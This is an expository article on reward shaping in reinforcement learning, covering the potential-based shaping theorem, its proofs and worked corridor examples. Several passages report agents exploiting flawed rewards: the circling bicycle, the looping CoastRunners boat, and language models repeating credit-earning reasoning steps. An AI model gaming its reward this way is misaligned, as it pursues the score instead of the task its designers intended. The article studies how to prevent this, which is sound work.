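# Reward shaping that preserves optimal policies: potentials, temporal-logic rewards and rewards learned from preferences

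## Why added rewards help and how they mislead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error rather than from examples of correct behaviour. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it learns to make its total reward as large as possible. Reward shaping is the practice of giving the agent extra reward during training, in addition to the reward that defines the task, so that it learns faster. But the extra reward can change which behaviour is best, and the agent then learns a different task from the one its designer intended.

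The word "shaping" comes from experimental psychology. B. F. Skinner found that to train a rat to push a lever, he had to reward any movement toward it, as Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. A rat that gets food only after pushing the lever may take a very long time to push it once, and an artificial agent has the same difficulty.

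### States, policies and returns

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step, the agent in state s picks an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ and gives the agent the reward R(s, a, s′).

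For example, suppose an agent moves along a row of four cells: A, B, C and a goal G. The state is the cell the agent occupies. The agent can step left or right from B and C but only right from A, and every step succeeds. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while all other steps give 0. This original reward, which defines what the agent is meant to achieve, is called the task reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

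"Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of how the agent got there. The corridor satisfies this. A task such as "visit A, and only then go to G" would not if the state recorded only the current cell, because the right reward for entering G would depend on whether the agent had already visited A.

A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards that the agent passes through. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards,

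r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

so walking straight from A to G has a return of 0 + 0 + 0.81 = 0.81. Discounting makes late rewards worth less than early ones, and it keeps the sum finite when a trajectory never ends. A reward of 1 on every step for ever comes to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. An endless stream of modest payments can therefore be worth more than one payment at the end of a task, and much of what goes wrong with added rewards comes from this.

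A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. The value V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Under the policy "always step right", the values of A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Stepping left from B first gives Q(B, left) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is lower than Q(B, right) = 0.9.

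An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state. There can be several, but they all share the same value functions, V∗ and Q∗, and in each state they pick an action with the highest Q∗. The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′) ]

E is the average over the possible next states. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. In the corridor, the only optimal policy is to step right everywhere.

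### Sparse reward

Most steps in the corridor give zero reward. Tasks with such sparse reward are slow to learn, and Sarsa, a simple standard algorithm, shows why. It keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the last action a little way towards r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next action. Suppose all estimates start at 0. Until the agent first enters G, every reward and every next estimate is 0, so the updates change nothing and the agent has no reason to prefer right to left. When it reaches G, only the estimate for stepping right from C goes up. The estimate for stepping right from B can rise only on a later visit, and the one for A later still.

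The time to the first success depends heavily on the distance to the goal. An agent that starts at A and moves left or right by coin toss needs 9 steps on average to reach G. If the goal were 100 steps away, it would need 10,000, because the expected time grows with the square of the distance. Larger problems can require far more experience. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of OpenAI Five, an agent that learned a video game by playing 180 years' worth of games for each day of training.

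More frequent rewards can let an agent learn a task it otherwise would not. In experiments published in 2016, a simulated glider had to learn to climb on columns of rising air. It failed when it was rewarded for altitude at the end of each flight and penalised for touching the ground. When it was instead rewarded every second for the speed and acceleration of the rising air around it, it learned to climb in spirals, and learning levelled off after a few hundred flights.

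Designers usually know something about what progress looks like, such as getting closer to a target or completing a first stage, so they add bonuses for it rather than make the agent discover it from nothing. The added bonus is called the shaping reward, written F, and the agent trains on R + F instead of R. Designers hope that a policy that is best under R + F is also best under R.

### The bicycle and the corridor

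*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early case in which an added reward misled an agent. The agent had to learn to keep a simulated bicycle upright and, at the same time, to drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around the starting point, because it collected rewards on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. Randløv and Alstrøm remark that this behaviour was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", in a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a talk about a 1999 paper of the same name. The physical stability of a bicycle riding in circles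 of a certain radius also contributed.

The learning algorithm worked correctly here, since it found a behaviour that collected a great deal of reward. The designers' mistake was in choosing what to reward.

The corridor shows the same mistake in numbers. Add a bonus of 1 for every step towards G, and nothing for a step back. Walking straight from A to G now earns the bonus three times and the task reward once:

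1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52

An agent that shuttles between A and B for ever earns the bonus on every other step:

1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

Shuttling earns a higher return than going to the goal, so the agent never reaches it. The agent can do slightly better still by walking to B and then shuttling between B and C, which is the optimal policy under the new reward, with a return of about 5.74.

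| Cell | V∗, task reward only | Best step | V∗, with the bonus | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | right | 5.74 | right |
| B | 0.90 | right | 5.26 | right |
| C | 1.00 | right, into G | 4.74 | left |

The bonus changes the best action only in C, the cell next to the goal. Entering G from C gives a reward of 2 but ends the episode, which also stops the bonuses. The bonus also reverses the order of the cells' values, so C, previously the most valuable of the three, is now the least valuable.

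In Klassen's example, which has no discounting, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward followed by a step back therefore gives a net reward of 1. If the agent can repeat this pair without limit, it can earn more that way than by reaching the goal.

### How general the problem is

Harutyunyan and colleagues later reproduced the effect in a simplified version of the bicycle problem, a 20 × 20 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. They gave one agent a bonus of 1 for every step right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal, and ran 50 trials of 100 episodes each. This agent got worse as training went on, because the more accurate its estimates became, the less reason it had to finish. As in the corridor, moving back and forth earns more than finishing. With their discount factor of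 0.99, and taking the goal to be worth 1, a direct walk of about 40 steps has a return of roughly 33, while stepping back and forth forever has a return of about 50.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, describe the general cause. Suppose each state has a score for how close it is to the goal, and the agent is rewarded for every rise in the score but not penalised for falls. On any loop, the total rise equals the total fall, so each lap earns half of the total movement in the score, which is more than zero whenever the score changes. In their grid-world tasks, moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and earns a total of about 2.0 if repeated forever. Reaching the goal earns about as much. In 20 training runs with a bonus that had no penalty for moving away, none of the agents learned the task.

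Whether a loop does harm depends on the task. Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried a naive bonus on cart-pole, a standard problem in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top of it. They rewarded the agent for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. The damage was smaller than on the grid, because the aim in cart-pole is to keep the episode going as long as possible, and a loop does that. But the bonus still changed which policy was optimal. An agent that held the pole perfectly upright would do the task as well as possible but earn no bonus, because the pole would never lean.

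The same pattern also appears in the training of language models. Some developers score a model's reasoning step by step, so that it earns partial credit before it reaches an answer. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models trained on such rewards often repeat early steps that are known to earn credit. Its remedy is a penalty of 0.3 for reasoning that loops without reaching the exact answer. This may well work for that particular loop, but someone had to predict or observe the loop in order to write the penalty.

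Another repair, giving each bonus only once, has a similar problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which deals with reward functions written by language models, notes that a one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate but can still change which trajectory earns the most reward. If the milestone lies off the best route, for instance, a large enough bonus makes the detour score higher than that route.

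Another fix is to make the bonus smaller. This works in the corridor, where stepping right everywhere stays optimal as long as the bonus is below about 0.27. But the limit depends on the discount factor, and at γ = 0.99 it drops to about 0.02. To work out the limit in a task of realistic size, the designer would have to know the best achievable returns, and would then have little need for shaping.

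Penalizing backward steps looks more promising. If a step back loses 1, the shuttle between A and B earns 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53, and walking straight to G is again far better. Randløv and Alstrøm had left out this penalty. We can't tell from one corridor whether this fix works in general, because other tasks may contain chance events, several goals or loops of any length. A designer wants added rewards that leave the optimal policies unchanged in every task, and wants to choose them without solving the task first. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that added rewards have this property when they are built from differences between the values of a "potential" that the designer assigns to each state. They also traced several well-known shaping failures to bonuses of other forms.

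A guarantee of this kind protects the task reward whether or not that reward is any good. In 2016 an OpenAI agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling through three targets instead of finishing the race, which earned it a higher score. The fault was in the game's scoring, and harmless shaping would have preserved it. In the corridor it was easy to assign a reward of 1 for entering G, but it is much harder to choose numbers for "keep visiting both rooms, and never enter the kitchen", or for folding a shirt neatly. For the room-visiting task, a designer can state the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, and translate the statement into rewards. For shirt folding, people can judge which of two attempts is better, and an algorithm can fit a reward to many such judgements.

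## The potential-based shaping theorem and its proof

A penalty for backward steps helps in the corridor because the agent loses on the way back roughly what it gained on the way out. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into an exact rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the shaping reward

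F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so the agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back down. Shaping of this form is potential-based shaping. The name comes from physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends on the heights of the start and the end but not on the path between them. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, made the analogy formal.

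In the corridor, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1, Φ(C) = 2 and Φ(G) = 0. The goal has potential 0 because the episode ends there, and the guarantee can fail if a final state has any other value. With γ = 0.9, the steps earn:

| Step | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| C to G | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| C to B | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 |

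Going from A to B earns 0.9, and coming back incurs a penalty of 1. The penalty comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the two cancel. If the bonus for going forwards were 1 instead, the delayed penalty would still be worth only 0.9, and the agent would gain 0.1 on each lap.

### The statement of the theorem

Take a set of states, a set of actions and a discount factor below 1. A shaping reward F is potential-based if there is a function Φ for which the formula above holds for every s, a and s′. The theorem has two halves:

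- **Sufficiency.** If F is potential-based, then for every transition function and every task reward R, the policies that are optimal under R + F are exactly those that are optimal under R.
- **Necessity.** If F is not potential-based, then there are some transition function and some task reward R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

The "transition function" gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. The wording of the second half follows the restatement in *Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing input features for classifiers. Undiscounted tasks need extra conditions on how episodes end.

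Sufficiency means that the designer can choose Φ without knowing the transition probabilities or the optimal policy, and even a very bad guess does not change which policies are optimal. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes updated in 2025, Porteus had already established a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method". Ng, Harada and Russell added the converse in 1999.

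### Summing the shaping along a trajectory

The quickest proof of sufficiency adds up the shaping that an agent collects along one trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, s_T. The reward at step t counts γᵗ times towards the return, so the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves. The factor of γ in the shaping reward makes the two copies the same size. Everything between the ends cancels, as in a folding telescope, which leaves

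γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the trajectory goes on forever and Φ is bounded, and it equals zero if the trajectory ends in a state with potential 0. In both cases, shaping contributes a total of −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence because it does not choose its starting state.

Take the direct path in the corridor, A-B-C-G. It collects shaping of 0.9, 0.8 and −2, with the discounted sum

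0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × (−2) = 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0

The detour A-B-A-B-C-G collects 0.9, −1, 0.9, 0.8 and −2:

0.9 − 0.9 + 0.729 + 0.5832 − 1.3122 = 0

Both sums equal −Φ(A), which is 0, so the returns are still 0.81 for the direct path and 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 for the detour, and the direct path remains better. An agent that shuttles between A and B forever also collects a total shaping reward of 0. It never earns the task reward, so its return is 0, whereas the naive bonus gave it 5.26.

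The proof also covers stochastic tasks. The sum is −Φ(s₀) on every trajectory from s₀, so its average is also −Φ(s₀), whatever the probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws the stronger conclusion that shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, not only the optimal policy, because it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount.

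With discounting, a loop can earn a nonzero shaping reward despite the cancellation. A loop of n steps that starts and ends in s earns (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is zero only if Φ(s) is. In the corridor, going from B to C and back earns 0.8 − 0.99 = −0.19. If the designer lowers the potentials of A, B and C by 10, so that Φ(B) = −9, the same loop earns +1.71. Unlike in the bicycle example, the agent still gains nothing overall from looping, because an agent that starts in B now collects a total of 9 in shaping whatever it does. If it makes the loop first, it gets 1.71 from the loop and then the usual 9 two steps late, discounted to 0.81 × 9 = 7.29, which again totals 9. The loop only brings part of that total forward, and the agent still loses reward because it takes longer to reach the goal.

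### The effect on action values

Many algorithms learn action values, so it helps to know what shaping does to them. A second proof starts from the Bellman optimality equation and gives the answer directly. Klassen sets it out in full. Begin with the optimal action values of the original task:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the average on the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again. The copy that is taken away can move inside the maximum, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′. The result is

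Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q∗(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward. Writing Q′(s, a) for Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) gives

Q′(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q′(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation of the shaped task. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q′ must be the optimal action values of the shaped task. Therefore

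Q′(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s)

In any given state, shaping lowers the values of all actions by the same amount. The same actions therefore remain best, including any that tie, so the two tasks have the same set of optimal policies.

| Action | Q∗, task reward only | Φ(s) | Q′, with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B, right | 0.90 | 1 | −0.10 |
| B, left | 0.729 | 1 | −0.271 |
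| C, right | 1.00 | 2 | −1.00 |
| C, left | 0.81 | 2 | −1.19 |

In both tasks, stepping right from B is worth 0.171 more than stepping left. The order of the cells' values is reversed, as it was under the naive bonus, but that does no harm here because an agent in B also receives 0.8 for stepping to C, which makes up for C's lower value.

The same identity holds for the action values of any fixed policy. As Klassen points out, a policy that falls short of the optimum by 0.05 in the shaped task therefore also falls short by 0.05 in the original task. This matters because training usually stops at a policy that is good but not quite optimal. *Reward Shaping* states the result in terms of the advantage function, Q(s, a) − V(s), which shaping leaves unchanged and which measures how an action compares with the best one available.

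### Why no other form is safe in every task

Proving necessity requires a counterexample for every F that is not potential-based. The following construction gives one when there are finitely many states, at least two actions and a discount factor below 1.

Suppose first that F depends on the action. Then for some transition from s to s′, F is larger for action a than for action b by some D > 0. Let both actions take the agent from s to s′ with certainty, and let the task reward be D/2 for b, 0 for a, and large and negative for any other action in s. Under the task reward alone, b is better than a by D/2. With shaping added, a is better by D/2, so the optimal action has changed.

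Now suppose that F depends only on s and s′. Pick any state z. If F did come from a potential, the telescoping sum would fix what that potential had to be: an agent that went from s to z and then stayed there would collect −Φ(s) in total. So define Φ by that total,

Φ(s) = −[ F(s, z) + γF(z, z) + γ²F(z, z) + … ]

and compute how far F is from the potential-based reward built on it:

L(s, s′) = F(s, s′) − [ γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ]

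This leftover L is zero for every step into z. It cannot be zero for every step, because F would then be potential-based. So L has some nonzero value D on at least one step, from x to y. By the sufficiency half, the potential-based part of F does not affect which policies are optimal, so only L can.

It remains to choose a task in which L changes the optimal policy. Let the agent in x choose between going straight to z and going through y. From y it can only go to z, and in z it can only stay. The task reward is −D/2 for the step from x to y and 0 for everything else. If D is positive, the direct route is optimal under the task reward. Adding L changes the total for the route through y from −D/2 to D/2, so that route becomes optimal. If D is negative, the route through y is optimal before L is added, and the direct route is optimal afterwards. In some cases two of the three states are the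 same, and the agent then repeats the step forever, which makes the totals larger in magnitude but does not change their signs.

The construction also shows that penalising backward steps, which works in the corridor, is not safe in every task. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 1 for each step forwards, a penalty of 1 for each step back and nothing for standing still, with γ = 0.9. If z is A, the formula gives Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1, and the leftover on the step from A to B is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the gain per lap found earlier. In the matching task, the agent in A can stand still or step to B, from which it has to come back, and each step to B has a reward of −0.05. The best policy under the task reward is to stand still. With the bonus and penalty added, each lap earns 1 − 0.05 − 0.9 = 0.05, so the optimal policy is to walk back and forth for ever.

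Necessity does not imply that every other form of F fails in every task. For example, the naive bonus did not change the corridor's optimal policy as long as the bonus was below about 0.27. But a designer who leaves the potential-based form loses the assurance that F preserves the optimal policies when the task is unknown. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, other transformations may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Multiplying the task reward by a positive constant also preserves the optimal policies in every task. This does not contradict the theorem, because the amount it adds depends on the task reward, while F is fixed in advance. The full set of rewards that share an optimal policy in one known environment is larger still.

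The original proof of necessity allowed any state to follow any other, but a designer who builds a grid world, for example, knows that the agent can't jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues showed that ruling out such jumps often does not make other forms of shaping safe. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. They also require that whenever two different states can follow a state, the agent could have separate actions that lead to them. Under these conditions, the only shaping rewards that preserve the optimal policies for every compatible environment and every task reward are still the potential-based ones, with a bounded potential.

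The corridor shows why in a few lines, since every step there succeeds. Suppose some F preserves the optimal policies for every task reward. It must then do so when the task reward is zero everywhere. With no reward at all, every policy is equally good, so every policy must also be equally good when the agent receives only F. Let W(s) be the return they all share from state s. Any step from s to s′ must then satisfy

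W(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γW(s′)

and rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = W(s) − γW(s′), which is potential-based with Φ = −W. Even complete knowledge of the corridor's map leaves no other choice, as long as the task reward could be anything.

### The optimal values as a potential

The theorem holds for any potential, so it doesn't help in choosing one. A natural ideal is to set Φ(s) equal to V∗(s), the optimal value of each state. Shaping lowers every value by Φ(s), so the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is then zero.

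In the corridor this means Φ(A) = 0.81, Φ(B) = 0.9, Φ(C) = 1 and Φ(G) = 0. The task reward plus the shaping reward is now 0 for every step to the right. Stepping left from B gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, and stepping left from C gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. Each penalty equals the long-run return the agent loses by stepping left instead of right, and the agent now receives it immediately.

Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, proved that this holds in general. The expected reward for an action, after shaping with V∗, is

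E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV∗(s′) ] − V∗(s) = Q∗(s, a) − max over a′ of Q∗(s, a′)

The right-hand side is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. An agent can therefore act optimally by looking only at the expected reward for its next step, even when the original reward is sparse.

Ng, Harada and Russell remarked that with this potential the agent would only need to learn the nonzero action values. Zou and colleagues object that this misses the main benefit, because the agent does not know beforehand which values are zero. They argue that learning becomes easy because the agent sees a mistake as soon as it makes one. This seems the better explanation, although it holds only on average. In a noisy environment, a good action can still bring a negative reward, and a bad action a positive one.

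A designer who knew V∗ would already have solved the task, so the potential is instead a rough estimate of V∗. Klassen describes two such estimates in the 1999 paper. The first is for a grid world in which each step gives a reward of −1. An attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so the agent makes about 0.8 cells of progress per attempt. Reaching the goal from d cells away therefore takes about d/0.8 steps, and the potential is −d/0.8. In the second grid world, the agent must collect four flags in order and then go to the goal, which makes five stages. The potential depends on the number n of stages completed. The designer assumes that the agent is halfway through the current stage on average, so the fraction of the task still to do is (5 − n − 0.5)/5. The designer multiplies this fraction by an estimated number of steps and negates the result.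 Neither estimate requires the designer to compute an optimal policy.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

For the simplest kind of agent, potential-based shaping is equivalent to a choice of starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents that use Q-learning and keep their estimates in a table with one entry for each state and action. Q-learning resembles Sarsa, but it moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), so it uses the best next action rather than the one the agent takes. One agent receives the shaping reward, while the other receives only the task reward but starts with every table entry for state s higher by Φ(s).

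Wiewiora proved that if the two agents go through the same experiences, their tables always change by the same amounts. Suppose the second table is still higher than the first by Φ(s) everywhere. After a step from s to s′ with task reward r, the first agent's error, the gap between its target and its old estimate, is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second agent receives no shaping, but its estimates contain the potentials, so its error is

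r + γ max over a′ of [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

We can move Φ(s′) outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions identical. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, so they still differ by Φ(s), and the same argument applies to the next step.

Here is one walk from A to G with the potentials 0, 1, 2 and 0. Each agent moves its estimate halfway towards the target:

| Estimate | Shaped agent, table starts at 0 | Unshaped agent, table starts at Φ | Change |
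|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0 → 0.45 | 0 → 0.45 | +0.45 |
| B, right | 0 → 0.40 | 1 → 1.40 | +0.40 |
| C, right | 0 → −0.50 | 2 → 1.50 | −0.50 |

An unshaped agent whose values started at 0 would have learned only about C on this first walk. Both agents in the table have also learned to prefer stepping right from B. But they now prefer stepping left from C, because Φ(C) = 2 overestimates the value of that cell and reaching the goal gave them less than that. More experience corrects this, but a poor potential can slow learning, just as poor starting values can.

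The two agents' tables change by equal amounts but hold different values. The agents still behave alike if they choose actions by a rule that depends only on the differences between the action values in a state, because adding a constant to all of those values then has no effect. Wiewiora calls such a rule "advantage-based". Examples are always taking the action with the highest value, taking it most of the time and a random action otherwise, and the softmax rule, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. A rule that made the probabilities proportional to the values would not qualify, because adding 10 to every value would make the probabilities more nearly equal. With an advantage-based rule, both agents have the same probability of taking each next action, so they learn in the same way throughout.

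The equivalence gives another way to understand the sufficiency half. Under standard conditions, Q-learning finds the correct values from any starting table, so the starting values cannot affect which policy it ends with. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and related algorithms. For tasks with discrete states, he advises initializing the table with the potential and leaving the rewards alone, which is simpler and has the same effect.

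The proof depends on storing the estimates in a table, where the designer can set each entry separately and changing one does not affect the others. A neural network computes all its estimates from shared parameters, so an update for one state changes the estimates for others, and the designer may not be able to initialize the network to Φ. Shaping still lets the designer use any function of the state as the potential. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may therefore offer some benefit when the states are continuous, but he left that analysis to later work.

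### Potentials that depend on the action

A potential on states can express "C is a good place to be", but a designer often has advice about actions, such as "in B, step right". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended potentials to pairs of states and actions. In their first method, look-ahead advice, the shaping reward is

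F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The sum along a trajectory still telescopes, but it now leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀). The agent does choose its first action, so this remainder is no longer out of its control. The action values become

Q′(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

and the amount subtracted can differ between actions in the same state.

Suppose that, to recommend the correct step in B, the designer sets Φ(B, right) = 1 and all other potentials to 0. The value of stepping right falls from 0.9 to −0.1, while the value of stepping left stays at 0.729. An agent that picks the action with the highest value will step left every time it reaches B, against the advice, and will never get to the goal.

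To correct for this, the agent adds the potential back when choosing an action and picks the one with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a). In B the two sums are −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 and 0.729 + 0 = 0.729, so the agent steps right. By the same algebra as before, look-ahead advice with this correction amounts to starting the table at Φ(s, a). Early in training, when the learned values are still near zero, the agent mostly follows the advice. As the learned values approach Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s, a), the added potential cancels out and the agent acts on the true values.

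The second method, look-back advice, compares the current action with the previous one:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous state, previous action)/γ

With the same potential, an agent that arrives in B from A receives 1 as soon as it steps right. On its next step, from C, it receives −1/0.9 ≈ −1.11, which is −1 after discounting. From any point on, the total shaping still to come is −Φ(previous state, previous action)/γ. This amount depends only on the previous step, so it is the same for every action now available, and the agent can choose the action with the highest value without any correction. However, the reward now also depends on the previous step, which the state does not record. A table indexed by the current state and action can therefore store only an average over the ways of arriving there, and this average shifts as the agent's policy changes during training.

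## Conditions under which the guarantee holds or fails

The telescoping sum leaves two terms, −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T). The agent cannot change the first, but it can affect the second because its actions affect where and when an episode ends. The proof also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training and that the designer's advice takes the form of a potential. Training often violates these assumptions, and at least one published method lost the guarantee without its designers noticing.

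### Where an episode ends

Suppose that an agent in state s can end the episode in two ways. Action a gives a task reward of 1 and leads to a terminal state with potential 0. Action b gives no task reward and leads to a terminal state with potential 2. With γ = 0.9, the totals are:

| Action | Task reward | γΦ(terminal state) | Total, before subtracting Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

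Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the reward for both actions, so this term doesn't affect the choice. Action a is best under the task reward, but b is best after shaping. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a similar case in which one option has a task reward of 100 and a terminal potential of 10, and the other has a task reward of 0 and a terminal potential of 1,000. Shaping reverses the choice whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

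Setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends fixes this. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) then vanishes on every trajectory, and the shaping reward on the last step cancels any potential the agent has built up, as the −2 for entering G did in the corridor. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last step. That only moves the problem back one step, because the sum then ends in γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1}), and the agent can still choose which state to finish from.

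Shaping can also change the optimal policy in a task with only one terminal state. Suppose the designer adds 0.2 to every reward in the corridor, favouring no cell over another. This is the same as giving every cell, including G, a potential of −2, since 0.9 × (−2) − (−2) = 0.2. An agent in C now earns 1.2 by entering G, but it can earn 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 by walking back and forth forever. If the designer sets Φ(G) to 0 and keeps the other potentials at −2, entering G from C earns 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, and finishing is best again.

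Without discounting, the rule can be looser. Grześ shows that all goal states may then share any constant potential, because every finished episode reaches exactly one goal and so collects the constant once. With discounting, the constant is worth less the later the episode ends, so it can give the agent a reason to finish earlier or later.

If training stops every episode after a fixed number of steps, any state can be terminal, including states the designer may not think of as terminal. In the corridor with potentials 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, consider an agent in B with one step left. Stepping right to C earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 more shaping reward than stepping left to A, so the agent would step right even if stepping left earned up to 1.8 more task reward. Grześ's rule sets the potential to 0 for the state where a particular trajectory stops, while the same state keeps its usual potential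 in trajectories that pass through it.

This applies when the learner treats the time limit as the end of the task, with no reward afterwards. Some algorithms instead treat it as an interruption and add the estimated value of the last state to the return. Shaping lowers this value by Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover term, so in that case the potential needs no adjustment.

Setting the potential of terminal states to zero preserves the optimal policies, but it can still affect the course of training. For instance, if the other potentials are negative, the agent receives a bonus on the last step even when the episode ends in failure.

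### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, and some methods compute it from the agent's own improving estimates. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential may change at every step if the shaping reward is

F = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s)

Here Φ_k is the potential at the time the agent arrived in s, and Φ_{k+1} is the potential at the time it arrives in s′. The proof uses the same telescoping sum. The agent gains γΦ₁(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and loses Φ₁(s₁) when it leaves, even if the designer has changed the potential in between. These two terms cancel after discounting, so the whole sum is again −Φ₀(s₀). The condition on terminal states still applies.

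The guarantee fails if a cell's potential changes while the agent is there and the shaping reward subtracts the new value when the agent leaves. Suppose the potential measures how unfamiliar a cell is, and it falls from 1 to 0.5 during the visit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gains 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on arrival. Subtracting 0.5 when it leaves removes only 0.45 after discounting, so the agent keeps 0.45 for visiting the cell. Subtracting the original 1 removes this gain.

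Before this proof, some researchers held that an agent could not settle on a policy until its potential had settled. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze where the shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a cell, they gave the cell a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, they drew the potential between 0 and the cell's distance from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. They ran each version 100 times, with 1,000 episodes per run. The agents still learned the 41-step route, but took longer than agents without shaping, as expected when the potentials carry no useful information.

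Shaping with a potential that changes during learning is not equivalent to setting the agent's starting values. A table initialised with Φ₀ reflects the initial potential but none of the later revisions, so an agent that starts from this table and one that receives the shaping rewards can choose different actions after the same experiences. For a single agent that meets the usual conditions for convergence, the difference is temporary.

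When several agents learn together, potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which two agents earn 10 if they make matching choices, lose 10 if their choices differ, and earn 5 if the first agent takes a safe route. Without shaping, the agents learned to match less than 10 per cent of the time and otherwise took the safe route. With random, changing potentials, they learned to match more often and never settled on mismatching, even when mismatching had the highest potential.

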